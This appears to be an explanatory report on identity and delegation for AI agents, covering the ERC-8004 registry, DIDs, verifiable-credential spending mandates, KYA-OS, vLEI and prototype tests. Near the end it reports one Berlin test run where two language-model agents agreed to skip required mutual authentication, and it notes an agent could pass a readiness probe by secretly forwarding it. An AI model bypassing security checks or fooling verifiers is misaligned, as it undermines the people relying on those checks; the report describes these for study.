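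A registrant can supply a link to the agent's description when she registers, but she doesn't know the agentId until the contract assigns it, so she can register first and add the link afterwards. On the Mantle blockchain's copy of the registry, the explorer site Mantlescan shows a registration on 15 February 2026 and a call to set a link 40 seconds later. Many registrants never add a link, which leaves an entry with an owner but no description.

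The last step has a safeguard that ERC-1056 lacks for delegates. Maria has to submit a signature from the new wallet and a deadline. The signature follows EIP-712, a format for structured messages that can tie it to one contract on one chain. A contract wallet has no private key, so the registry calls the wallet's own code to check the signature. Without this check, Maria could attach a well-known company's address to her agent and make the company's payments look like the agent's own.

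When Maria sells or gives away the token, the contract clears the agentWallet, so the old agent process can't keep acting under the new owner's identity. The new owner has to appoint a new wallet with a fresh signature. The contract doesn't clear the other data that owners can store in the registry under names of their choice. If Maria had published an Ed25519 key there, it would remain until the new owner changed it. Verifiers that rely on such a key need to check whether the token has changed hands.

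A transfer gives the agent's entire record to a new owner, with the same agentId and the feedback attached to it. Quicknode presents this as a reason for choosing ERC-721, since a company that buys an agent also gets its history. However, a hotel that has learned to trust agent 22 may be relying on feedback about a previous owner's work with different software. The hotel would have to check the event history to find the transfer.

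Sources disagree about the purpose of the agentWallet. Quicknode calls it the address the agent signs with, and advises verifiers to treat a signature from any other address as unverified. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, the documentation for an adapted copy of the contracts, calls it a receiving wallet, and Xiong and colleagues use it to trace payments to agents. The registry checks only that the wallet's holder agreed to the entry. If Maria enters a savings wallet whose key stays offline, a hotel that follows Quicknode's advice will reject her agent's signatures. If she enters the agent's signing address, the agent's income goes to an account whose key is kept on a running server. Services that want to use the field for logins should first agree on its meaning.

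Most information about an agent is stored outside the blockchain, in the registration file. If the token's link to this file is an ordinary web address, whoever runs the server can change the file without leaving a trace in the contract. A link to IPFS, a peer-to-peer storage network, contains a hash of the file, so readers can detect any change. The owner can still point the token to a different file, but the old link remains in the event history. The owner can also put the whole file inside the link, which makes it as durable as the chain but more expensive to store.

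Anyone can read the registry without permission. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) first searched for transfers from the zero address, which mark new tokens. For each token, it called ownerOf to get the owner and tokenURI to get the link, then downloaded the linked file. It read all contract state at one fixed block, number 24,839,925, so that changes during collection couldn't mix old and new data. The linked files could still change during collection, because a web server supplies only the current version of its file.

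### What changed between the drafts and the deployed contract

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), from August 2025, had no token. An entry consisted of a number, a web domain and an Ethereum address. The same address identified the agent and authorised changes to its entry, so one key served both administrative and operational purposes. The agent's description was its agent card, the file in which an A2A agent lists its skills, hosted at a standard location on the domain.

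Ethereum also publishes a later draft, which introduced the ERC-721 token and the separate registration file. The deployed version renamed parts of the file and added the rules for the wallet.

| | August 2025 draft | Later draft | Deployed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Number, domain and address | ERC-721 token | ERC-721 token |
| Who can change it | The registered address | The token's owner or an operator | The token's owner or an operator |
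| Description | Agent card on the domain | Linked file with a list of "endpoints" | Linked file with a list of "services" |
| agentWallet | None | Optional entry without proof of control | New wallet must sign; cleared on transfer |
| Domain | Required, but the contract does not check it | No check defined | Optional check outside the contract |

Software written for the August draft would call functions such as New and ResolveByDomain, which the deployed registry doesn't have. The deployed contract could change again, because whoever holds its upgrade rights can replace the code.

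### The optional domain check

Domains caused a problem in the first draft of *ERC-8004* because a smart contract can't check a website. One contributor to the proposal's discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum described how somebody could register a non-existent agent under the forum's own domain. The contract would have accepted the entry, even though people visiting the site could see that no agent card there pointed back to it. When the domain's real owner tried to register, the contract would have had to reject the registration or let two agents claim the same domain.

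The deployed version does not store domains in the contract's table. A registration file can list any web address as a service, even one that belongs to somebody else, so the airline proves that it controls booking.example by putting a file called agent-registration.json in a standard folder on that site. The file contains the registry's address and the agentId.

1. It reads the link from the registry and downloads the registration file.
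2. It finds a service at booking.example in that file.
3. It downloads agent-registration.json from booking.example over HTTPS.
4. It checks that the registry's address and the agentId in the second file match the token.

An impostor can copy the airline's name and web address into a registration file, but can't place the matching file on the airline's server. If the check succeeds, the token's owner and the domain's operator have each named the other. Verifiers should repeat the check periodically, because the domain may change hands or the airline may withdraw its file.

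An agent that uses this check to prove its connection to a company still relies on the Web PKI, because the check involves an HTTPS download. The registry adds a public history of changes and an identifier that can outlast the domain. An agent without a domain, such as one running on Maria's phone, can't use the check.

### Why ERC-8004 is not a DID method

An ERC-8004 identifier does not start with "did:", and the standard has no rules for turning a token into a DID document. The hotel's resolver therefore could not determine which keys are valid for logging in and which are valid only for signing statements. A service could still build a login on the registry by having the agent sign a nonce and checking that the signer's address matches the agentWallet, but it would have to define the messages itself.

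The two systems can work together, because the registration file can list a DID among the agent's services. Maria could register her agent so that others can find it, and keep its keys under did:ethr or did:webvh. The hotel would find the agent through the token, take the DID from the file and use it for the login. As with the "alsoKnownAs" field, the hotel should trust the entry only if the DID document, or a statement signed with one of its keys, also names the token.

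Ethereum's *Minimal Agent Registry* proposes a simpler design that keeps all of an agent's description on the blockchain and lets anyone set up their own registry, whereas ERC-8004 is intended to have one shared registry per chain. Storing the full description on-chain would remove the dependence on outside servers, but long descriptions would incur higher fees. Verifiers would also have to decide which registries to accept.

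### Ledgers run by named organisations

On Ethereum, anyone who puts up the required deposit can help validate the chain, and anyone who pays the fee can send a transaction. A permissioned ledger reserves validation, and often writing, for approved participants. Hyperledger Indy is open-source software for ledgers of this kind, designed for DIDs and verifiable credentials. The founders of an Indy network choose the organisations that run its nodes, which might be universities, banks and public agencies. The ledger lists those nodes.

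Because the nodes are known, they can agree by voting. Indy's procedure tolerates *f* faulty or dishonest nodes if the network has at least 3*f* + 1 in total, so a network of 25 nodes can tolerate eight. The participants don't need a cryptocurrency to reward validators, although a network may charge for writing to the ledger.

Indy uses a fixed set of transaction types instead of general smart contracts. One type records a DID and its public key, and another adds data such as a network address. On a typical public network, Maria can add a new DID only if an endorser, an organisation with permission to write, also signs the transaction. She can later replace her key by sending a transaction signed with the current one. Other transaction types record the formats of credentials and the keys that issuers use to sign them, but the credentials themselves stay with their holders.

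Anyone can usually read the registry. A hotel can ask a single node for a DID's key and receive a proof that ties the answer to a state of the ledger signed by enough of the other nodes. One dishonest node therefore can't invent a key, though it could return an outdated one if the hotel doesn't check when the signatures were made.

The endorser's role resembles that of a CA because it has to approve each newcomer. Depending on the network's rules, it may approve Maria to write without checking who she is. For a company that starts thousands of agents an hour, an outside endorser would be an obstacle unless the company could become an endorser itself.

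Smart-contract registries can also run on permissioned chains. The did:ethr specification allows private and consortium chains, where the calls are the same as on Ethereum but different organisations run the nodes. The European Commission's blockchain infrastructure, EBSI, likewise uses a smart contract to register and look up its own did:ebsi identifiers, as described in *DID Registry API v4*. The Berlin proposal, in which several organisations would jointly govern a ledger for agents, could use either design.

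| | did:ethr on Ethereum | ERC-8004 on Ethereum | Typical public Indy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can create an identity | Anyone, without a transaction | Anyone who pays the fee | Anyone with an endorser's approval |
| Who can change it | The current owner | The token's owner or an operator | The holder of the DID's current key |
| Who can read it | Anyone | Anyone, if the linked file is still online | Anyone |
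| What is on the ledger | Owner, delegates, public keys and service addresses | Owner, agentWallet, link and optional data | DIDs, public keys and credential formats |
| What is elsewhere | Credentials | Usually the agent's description and services | Credentials and personal data |

The differences also affect privacy. Creating a did:ethr identifier leaves no public record, so Maria could use one DID for the hotel and another for the airline at no cost. Once she adds a delegate, everyone can see the change and the account that paid for it, even after she revokes the permission. An ERC-8004 agent is public from its first transaction, as a directory entry has to be. That suits the airline's agent, which customers are meant to find, better than an agent that books one person's travel.

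## How is an agent's key tied to a user, a company or a permission?

Before an online shop sells anything to Maria's agent, it may want to know who Maria is and whether she has allowed the agent to spend her money. Somebody has to state these facts in a form the shop can check, usually a verifiable credential, because neither a DID login nor a registry can supply them.

### What a credential contains

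W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025) describes three main roles. An issuer creates the credential, a holder keeps it and shows it to others, and a verifier checks it. A university, for example, issues a degree certificate to a graduate, who shows it to an employer. Version 2.0 of the format became a W3C standard in May 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*.

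An issuer doesn't have to be an institution. Maria can sign a credential with her own key, and this is how she can give her agent permission to spend. Payment companies call such a permission a mandate. Suppose she lets the agent spend up to 200 euros on things for a trip, until Friday evening. With some required fields left out, the credential could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "SpendingMandate"],
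  "issuer": "did:example:maria",
  "validUntil": "2026-12-11T18:00:00Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:example:trip-agent-7",
    "mayBuy": "travel goods",
    "maxTotal": "200 EUR",
    "mayDelegate": true
  },
  "credentialStatus": {
    "statusListIndex": "48213",
    "statusListCredential": "wallet.example/status/3"
  },
  "proof": {
    "verificationMethod": "did:example:maria#key-1",
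    "proofValue": "z3FvT8...9Qe"
  }
}
```

The terms under "credentialSubject" are invented for this example, because the W3C's data model leaves the content of the statements to issuers. A shop can apply Maria's limit only if its software can interpret "maxTotal", so the issuer and the shop need a shared vocabulary as well as a shared format.

Anyone who sees the credential can copy it, so the shop also runs the challenge and response used in a DID login. The agent has to sign the challenge with a key listed under the DID in "credentialSubject", which a thief with only a copy of the credential can't do. Because the credential names a DID rather than a key, it stays valid after a key rotation.

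Maria can revoke the mandate if she changes her mind before Friday. The "credentialStatus" entry points to a status list, a signed file with one bit for each credential. The mandate's bit, at position 48,213, is 0 while the mandate is valid and changes to 1 if Maria revokes it. The shop downloads the whole list, so the list's host can't tell which credential the shop is checking. The W3C's current format requires at least 131,072 positions, or 16 kilobytes before compression. A large list hides Maria only if it also covers many other people's credentials, so she would probably let the company behind her wallet app run it. That company could then revoke her mandates without asking her, or fail to revoke them when she asks.

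The shop may also want to know something about Maria herself. Her bank could issue her a credential with her name, address and date of birth, but a shop that sells her a suitcase has no need for her birthday. Selective disclosure lets her agent show some statements and withhold the rest. In a common version, the bank picks a random string, called a salt, for each statement and computes

*h* = H(salt ‖ name of the statement ‖ value)

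The bank signs the list of hashes and gives Maria the salts and values. To show her name, the agent sends the name and its salt, and the shop recomputes the hash and checks that it is in the signed list. If the hashes were unsalted, the shop could find her birthday in an instant by hashing all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century. Newer methods can also prove a fact about a value without showing it, such as that a spending limit is high enough for a purchase.

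### From Maria to the shop, link by link

On Monday the agent starts a sub-agent to find a suitcase. The sub-agent will exist for two days at most, so it generates a did:key identifier for itself. The agent uses its operational key to sign a second mandate, which gives the sub-agent part of the authority in the agent's own mandate. The bank's credential and the two mandates form a chain of three links.

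| | Identity credential | Maria's mandate | Sub-agent's mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Maria's bank | Maria | trip-agent-7 |
| Subject | Maria | trip-agent-7 | The sub-agent |
| Statement | The bank has checked who she is | May spend up to €200 on travel goods and may delegate | May spend up to €80 on a suitcase and may not delegate |
| Expires | In a year | Friday, 18:00 | Wednesday, 18:00 |

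On Tuesday the sub-agent finds a suitcase for 74 euros. It sends the shop the order, all three credentials, and a signature that covers the order, the shop's nonce and the shop's name. The shop then checks the chain of credentials from the bottom up.

1. It computes the sub-agent's public key from the did:key identifier and checks the signature on the order.
2. It checks that the last mandate names this sub-agent, and that a key listed in trip-agent-7's DID document for signing statements produced the mandate's signature.
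3. It checks that Maria's mandate names trip-agent-7, allows delegation and carries a valid signature from Maria's DID.
4. It checks that the bank's credential names Maria's DID, and that this bank is one whose word the shop accepts.
5. It checks that none of the credentials has expired or been revoked.
6. It checks that the sub-agent's mandate grants no more than Maria's, and that a suitcase for 74 euros falls within it.

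For mandates *M*₁ to *Mₙ*, counted from Maria downwards, every step must satisfy

issuer(*Mᵢ*₊₁) = subject(*Mᵢ*), limit(*Mᵢ*₊₁) ≤ limit(*Mᵢ*), expiry(*Mᵢ*₊₁) ≤ expiry(*Mᵢ*)

and the list of permitted purchases may only shrink. If Maria revokes her mandate, everything below it fails too, so she can stop a sub-agent she has never heard of. Key rotation can break the chain by accident. If she replaces the agent's key on Tuesday morning, a shop that reads the current DID document will reject the mandate that the agent signed on Monday, and the agent has to issue a new one.

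These checks still don't enforce the 200-euro limit. The agent could give 80 euros each to three sub-agents, who buy from three shops. Every chain is valid and every purchase is within its mandate, but Maria has spent up to 240 euros. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a paper from the foundation behind a worldwide numbering system for companies, separates a mandate's document from its state. The document sets out who may do what, and doesn't change after the issuer signs it. The state includes how much of the limit the agent has used, and can change between any two purchases. A card network checks the available funds at each payment, but on open payment systems no single intermediary keeps the count. The signed chain proves who gave permission, but Maria also needs a party that holds the money, such as her bank or a smart contract, to keep the count. That party enforces the limit by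 approving a payment *p* only if *S* + *p* ≤ 200, where *S* is the amount already spent.

Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard let every service in a chain of several agents verify which person the chain began with. Developers have since published a specification meant to do this. The earliest detailed proposal for AI agents relied mostly on the login systems people already use.

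### Building on existing logins

Many agents now impersonate their users by logging in with the user's password or reusing the user's access token, so the service's records show only the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it, so that the records show who did what from the first step.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a service to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. The design extends OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons. A user, Maria, logs in with her OpenID provider, the company that runs her login account, and registers her agent there. The provider issues the usual token about Maria and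 a second token describing the agent. Maria then signs a delegation token that refers to both, for example by their hashes, and states the agent's permissions and an expiry time. A shop that trusts the provider can check all three tokens.

The agent's token can also describe what the agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that helps a doctor through a telemedicine portal. The portal treats the agent as if it had a doctor's abilities and gives it a record that includes a video assessment, which the agent can't watch. If the token had stated this limit, the portal could have sent the video to a human.

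This design has more mature software than verifiable credentials do for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting them to one recipient. But it depends on a central provider, which can log where Maria's agent goes. South and colleagues expect the most practical approach to be using familiar OpenID tokens for the connection and putting verifiable credentials inside them for richer statements.

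South and colleagues also deal with how Maria states her limits. She might tell the agent to buy what she needs but nothing extravagant. A language model can act on that instruction, but a shop can't check it, and an attacker's text might get the model to ignore it. They therefore want software to enforce precise rules about which resources an agent may use. A language model translates Maria's instructions into these rules, and she reviews them before they take effect. The review is the weak point, because people who see too many requests for approval start to approve them without reading them.

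### Carrying the proof with each request

KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) has relied on DIDs and verifiable credentials from the start. Vouched, a company that sells identity checks, developed it under the name MCP-I and donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) in March 2026. DIF renamed it in April because it now covers more than MCP (DIF, *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*, 2026). Vouched and DIF released version 1.0.0 of the specification about four months after the donation.

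Keisner and Hobbs, in *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, compare the design to a power of attorney. A title company can let a stranger close a house sale because a notarised document names the owner, the attorney and the permitted act. An agent likewise presents its own DID, along with a credential that links the user to the request and a delegation credential from the user. Often a proxy, a program that sits in front of the service, checks these and passes on only acceptable requests.

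The agent can start without the delegation. In the code published as *kya-os-mcp*, an agent that tries to check out without one gets an error with a link to a consent page. Once Maria opens the page and approves, the software issues a credential limited to that task, and the agent tries again. KYA-OS also attaches a signed proof to each tool call an agent makes. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Protocol Schemas* define this proof as covering the request and the response, so either side can later show what the agent asked for and what it received.

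For longer chains, Vouched requires the limits to tighten at every step, as in Maria's example, and calls for the recipient to be able to verify the whole chain without contacting the issuer. A shop can then verify the chain while the issuer is offline, and the issuer finds it harder to track Maria. But the shop may rely on a status list it downloaded hours ago and accept a mandate that Maria has since revoked.

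KYA-OS has three levels of conformance. At the first, a service can keep using existing login tokens. The second adds full delegation checks and support for revocation, and the third adds permanent audit records. A company that advertises KYA-OS support without naming a level may therefore not fully check Maria's mandate.

### Acting for a company

An airline's agent needs to show which company it represents, and a company can only sign through a person or a machine. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company worldwide. Birch (2026) explains in *The Know-Your-Business Business* that the G20 and the Financial Stability Board introduced it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to tell which firms were exposed to which. The board set up the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) in 2014 to run the system.

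A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is only a number, which anyone can copy. GLEIF's verifiable LEI (vLEI) adds credentials and uses KERI's signed logs to record the keys. GLEIF approves issuers, an issuer gives the company a credential, and further credentials name the people who hold roles in it, such as the chief financial officer. For agents, GLEIF proposes another credential, the Agent Mandate Credential, which an authorised officer would sign.

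Suppose a financial officer lets an agent exchange the company's spare cash between currencies, up to a fixed amount per transaction. The agent sends the payment provider an instruction, along with the chain of credentials that runs from the company's LEI through the officer to the mandate. The provider checks each credential, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate, compares the instruction with the limit and makes the payment. The agent never handles the company's banking passwords. Its identifier would come from the officer's KERI log, so the agent would be linked to the officer from its first day.

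The last link isn't ready for general use. GLEIF says that an industry group still has to define the credential's exact fields, and that the model can't scale until payment providers have a standard interface for checking the credential. Whether an agent may pass on its mandate is also undecided, and the proposed pilot for supplier payments excludes such delegation. The Agent-Anchor prototype binds company credentials to an automated agent, but GLEIF says it is not yet a deployed product.

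A larger limit is that most businesses have no LEI. Birch counts just over three million LEIs, while one commercial database tracks more than 625 million businesses, so roughly one business in 200 has one. Most of those are firms that are legally required to get an LEI, and the system doesn't cover consumers like Maria.

Long chains also take longer to verify. GLEIF considers about 28 million routine purchases a day in the United States, such as rides and groceries, each with four credentials. If the verifier already has recent keys and revocation data, it can check a chain in about a millisecond, and one server could handle all of these purchases. If it has to fetch everything afresh, each chain takes several seconds and the same volume needs thousands of servers. These are rough estimates that GLEIF wants tested, but the gap is so wide that large services will store and reuse the data.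 A revoked agent can then keep buying until the service updates its stored data.

### Issuers do much of what CAs did

Maria's chain ends with her bank's signature, and the airline's with GLEIF's. The bank and GLEIF do much the same work as certificate authorities (CAs). They check applicants or accredit others to do so, sign the result, withdraw statements that are no longer true and guard a signing key. Anyone who stole that key could create credentials for customers or companies that don't exist. Identity Week's *ISO standardises GLEIF's digital organisational identity* calls GLEIF the "root of trust" of its system, which is the role of a root certificate on the web. Under GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework v4.0* (2026), the foundation both governs and administers the system, although a committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions oversees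 it. Some organisations work in both systems. Asset Servicing Times' *GLEIF qualifies TrustAsia as vLEI Issuer* reports that GLEIF has approved TrustAsia, which also runs a web CA, to issue vLEIs.

Maria signs the mandate that gives her agent permission, and no outside organisation has to approve it. The shop needs an issuer only for facts that she can't establish by herself, such as her legal name or a company's registration.

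A shop can also choose which statements to accept from each issuer. It might accept a bank's statement of Maria's identity and a university's statement of her degree, but not the reverse. This improves on the Web PKI, where any accepted CA can generally vouch for any name. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023) leaves such decisions to verifiers, which apply their own policies to the issuer, signature, subject and statements. A valid signature from an unknown issuer gives the shop no reason to believe the statement.

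A large bank can keep its own list of accepted issuers, but a small shop can't investigate every bank and identity service. *Verifiable Issuers and Verifiers v0.2*, a draft from a W3C community group, describes lists that they could share. A government could, for instance, publish a list of accredited universities so that employers can check that a diploma comes from one of them. Such lists can also protect holders. Passport chips already release fingerprints only to authorised readers, and a list of approved verifiers could similarly stop Maria's agent from giving her address to anyone who asks.

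Whoever maintains a popular list gains some of the power that browser makers have over CAs. There is no single list, so one shop may reject a credential that another accepts. Small shops will probably adopt whatever list their payment provider uses, and a few large providers could then decide which issuers shops trust.

### Does the agent's identifier expose its user?

A permanent identifier that helps one service recognise an agent also helps others recognise it. If trip-agent-7 books a hotel, buys medicine and contacts a recruiter, the three businesses can compare records and find that they share a customer. Flanagan (2026) raised this concern in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Ordinary web tracking might show that a user visited several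 airline sites, while her instructions to an agent could show that she needs a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose time-limited delegations that tie every autonomous agent to a responsible human, so that owners can't disown what their agents do. Flanagan responds to such demands by arguing that a service can often establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it. Maria's bank could meet both aims by stating only that it has verified the customer behind the mandate. The shop would not see her name, but after a fraud it could ask the bank, or a court, to identify her. The bank would therefore have to keep records that Maria might not want it to keep.

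The usual technical remedy is a pairwise DID, a separate identifier for each relationship. Maria's agent would use one DID with the hotel and another with the pharmacy, and keep each for as long as that relationship lasts. South and colleagues similarly suggest separate credentials for an assistant's work and personal tasks, so that services can refuse actions that mix the two.

Giving the agent a different DID for each shop doesn't stop shops from matching their records if other identifiers stay the same. Maria's own DID appears as the issuer of each mandate, so she also needs a separate one for each relationship. Her bank's credential is harder to vary. Even if the agent discloses only one statement from it, every shop sees the same signature and the same position on the status list, and either is enough to match the records. The bank can issue a batch of single-use credentials, each for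 a different DID, or use a signature scheme such as BBS, which lets the agent prove that it has a signed credential without showing the signature. Even with these measures, shops can match their records if Maria gives them all the same delivery address and card number.

Separate identifiers also prevent Maria's agent from carrying a good record from one business to another. The airline can't see that the hotel has dealt with the agent for a year without trouble unless the hotel issues a credential that records this.

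## How well do these systems work in tests and in use?

Two research teams have built DID logins for agents and measured their performance, one on an Ethereum test network and the other on a Hyperledger Indy test ledger. Other researchers have studied ERC-8004 in public use, since anyone can read its registrations and ratings. In the prototypes, agents could authenticate each other in seconds when ordinary software ran the login, but the process was unreliable when a language model ran it. ERC-8004 has hundreds of thousands of registrations. Most of those researchers have examined declare no service, and their ratings cost almost nothing to fake.

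### What a DID login costs

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a login system for agents on ERC-1056, the registry contract behind did:ethr. Each agent has an administrative key and an operational key, and the paper's sample DID document gives them separate uses, as the document for trip-agent-7 does. But the prototype uses did:ethr, so the administrative key also works for login unless AgentDID's software prevents it.

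The design also has issuers test an agent before vouching for it. An issuer confirms who controls the agent, calls each tool the agent claims to have, and runs standard benchmarks. To check which language model the agent uses, the issuer sends a new prompt and searches the answer for a watermark, a hidden pattern that a developer can build into a model's text. This works only for models with a watermark that outsiders can detect, and the controller could switch models after the check. In the prototype, the issuer fills in a stored template with the agent's DID and signs it. The experiments don't measure how well the watermark check works.

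When one agent contacts another, the verifier runs three checks.

1. The agent signs a nonce and presents its credentials. The verifier looks up the DIDs of the agent and the issuers, then checks the signatures, issuers, subjects and expiry dates.
2. A readiness probe tests whether the agent is working. In the experiment, the agent had to summarise a random piece of text in one sentence, look up the time, and compute the text's hash with a tool. The verifier can check the hash exactly, and it uses a language model to judge whether the rest of the answer matches the tools' output. A slow answer suggests that the agent is busy.
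3. A context check tests whether both sides have the same record of their conversation. Each puts its record into a standard format and hashes it, and the agent signs its hash and sends it over. If the agent has restarted and lost part of the conversation, the hashes differ.

The last two checks are useful because a credential from June can't show that an agent still works in December, but they are easy to overrate. An agent that secretly forwards the probe to a more capable agent would pass. Matching hashes show that the agent's software has the transcript, but not that its language model is using it.

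Anyone can create a did:ethr identifier for free, but adding the operational key takes a transaction. In 100 registrations on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network, this used 58,238 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of the computing work that users pay for. Coins on a test network are worthless, so Xu and colleagues estimated the cost from average prices on the main network between December 2024 and November 2025. A unit of gas cost 4.88 gwei (billionths of an ether), and an ether cost $3,121.34:

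58,238 × 4.88 × 10⁻⁹ × $3,121.34 ≈ $0.887

Registering an agent took 15.37 seconds, mainly because the network had to confirm the transaction, and the paper estimates the cost at $0.88. At that price, a company that starts 1,000 agents an hour would pay $880 an hour, so the free did:key method suits short-lived agents better. The estimate is probably too high for 2026. Xiong and colleagues found that posting an ERC-8004 rating on Ethereum, which also takes a contract call, cost a median of 5.5 cents between late January and mid-May.

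Xu and colleagues timed the login with between one and 50 pairs of agents running at once. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, the readiness probe took about as long, and the context check took less than a second. The total stayed at about 13.5 seconds as the number of pairs grew. The system completed 0.07 runs a second with one pair and 3.25 with 50.

If each run takes *T* seconds, *N* pairs running in parallel complete about *N*/*T* runs a second. Fifty pairs at 13.5 seconds per run would complete 3.7 runs a second, so the measured figure is slightly below perfect scaling. The test was small and didn't reach the system's limit. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 388,051 payments a day on the Base blockchain through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for individual web requests. That is 4.5 payments a second, a higher rate than AgentDID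 handled in its largest test, though an agent that stays logged in wouldn't need a new login for every payment.

Waiting for the blockchain and the network took up most of the 6.5 seconds, and checking the signatures took only a small part. Verifiers could shorten the wait by running their own copy of the chain or reusing documents they have already fetched, though a stored document may list an outdated key.

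### What AgentDID's security proof covers

Xu and colleagues also prove that an attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of making an honest verifier accept a false identity or a false report of an agent's state. This holds even if the attacker controls the network and some of the agents. The proof assumes that the watermark is secure and that nobody can forge signatures or credentials, or find two inputs with the same hash.

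The proof for identities considers whether an attacker could sign the verifier's nonce without the operational key, invent a credential from an accepted issuer, or make the DID lookup return the wrong key. The first two would require forging a signature or a credential, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. The proof excludes the third by assuming that lookup works correctly, although the theorem doesn't list that assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't protect a verifier that relies on a dishonest resolver. It also doesn't cover a stolen operational key, because a thief who has the key can make genuine signatures.

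The argument about the context check is weaker. According to the proof, an attacker who wanted to hide a changed conversation would have to forge the agent's signature on a false hash. But an attacker who has taken over the agent can already sign with its key, so they could sign the hash the verifier expects while the agent's language model works from an altered conversation.

### Letting a language model run the login

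AgentDID authenticates agents with ordinary code, but in the Berlin prototype, Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues put language models in charge of authentication. They set up two organisations with two agents each, and built one pair with LangChain and the other with AutoGen, both agent toolkits. A new agent starts with a basic credential that identifies it only as one of its organisation's agents. It logs in to the organisation's issuing agent, which must also prove its identity, and receives a fuller credential. Agents from the two organisations then use their fuller credentials to authenticate each other over A2A. Their public keys are on an Indy test ledger that the Canadian province of British Columbia operates.

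Separate software tools created and checked the signatures, because a language model can't do this by itself. The models followed written instructions to read each message, choose the next step, and pass credentials to the tools or the other agent. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues chose this design because a model can interpret credentials that contain free text and can adapt the procedure to the situation.

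The paper refers to five OpenAI models but names four: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Results varied widely between models, and none was fully reliable. GPT-4.1 did well in two of the three procedures.

| Procedure | Runs per model | Completion with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual login and issue of a credential, LangChain | 100 | Low |
| Mutual login and issue of a credential, AutoGen | 100 | Nearly every run |
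| Mutual login between organisations over A2A | 10 | Nearly every run |

The LangChain and AutoGen agents had almost the same instructions, so the wording doesn't explain the gap between them. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues attribute part of the gap to differences in how the toolkits connect models to tools. A login that works with one toolkit may therefore fail with another.

Some agents lost track of data they had already received and asked for it again. Others completed the login and then waited indefinitely instead of requesting the credential. In several runs a model changed a credential while passing it on, for example by dropping a required field or misspelling an attribute, so the signature no longer matched. The signature check correctly rejected these credentials, and the login failed. Some other checks failed through no fault of the models, because the software couldn't load the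 definitions of terms used in a credential.

In one run, the agents bypassed a security check. Their instructions required both to authenticate themselves before issuing a credential, but one failed to, and they agreed that authentication in one direction was enough. The four named models account for 840 runs, so this was rare, but one case is too few to estimate a rate. Stronger cryptography would not have helped, because nobody forged anything. Ordinary code can prevent this mistake by refusing to issue a credential until both checks have succeeded. GPT-4.1 and the other models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

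Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to make that kind of change. Ordinary code would handle the credentials, and the language model would decide when to start a conversation, whether to share a credential, and how to interpret free text. They caution that their results depend on this prototype and don't prove that a language model could never run a login safely.

In the Berlin tests, looking up DIDs and running the tools took less than 1% of the total time, whereas lookups and network delays took up most of AgentDID's authentication time. This is mainly because language models had to process every step in turn in the Berlin tests, while AgentDID doesn't use one for authentication. Each Berlin credential was a long piece of structured text that passed through the models several times. When a misspelled attribute caused a problem, the agents sometimes asked each other to try again, which added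 more model calls. AgentDID's readiness probe does use a language model, and it took about as long as the whole authentication step.

The ledgers may also have contributed to the difference. An Indy node can return a DID's current key directly, while a did:ethr resolver has to rebuild the document from past events.

### Who has registered with ERC-8004?

Anyone who pays a small fee can register an agent with ERC-8004, so the number of registrations is weak evidence of how many agents are operating. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum and on BNB Smart Chain and Base, two cheaper blockchains that run the same kind of contracts. They found 173,473 registrations and tried to download the file linked to each.

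| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Share of agents held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

About 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total, had both a valid file and a declared service. The paper's abstract calls these services "live", but the figure in the body is based on what the files declare. Some declared addresses may not respond, so fewer agents may be reachable. Some agents without a valid file may also work, but people can't find their services through the registry.

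Some of the empty entries could belong to agents still being prepared, but few owners come back to add a link. Among agents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain that got their first link after registration, more than 90% got it within a day. Across all three chains, 0.9% of agents had both a fuller-than-average file and any sign of upkeep by the owner after the initial setup.

The files on BNB Smart Chain are more often valid, but many are copies of a template. Of the agents there with a usable description, 91.2% advertise trading, mostly using one of two standard texts. Across the three chains, 98,702 agents have usable descriptions, but they share only 14,530 different texts. A service that searches the registry for a trading agent would find tens of thousands of nearly identical entries, few of which list a way to contact the agent.

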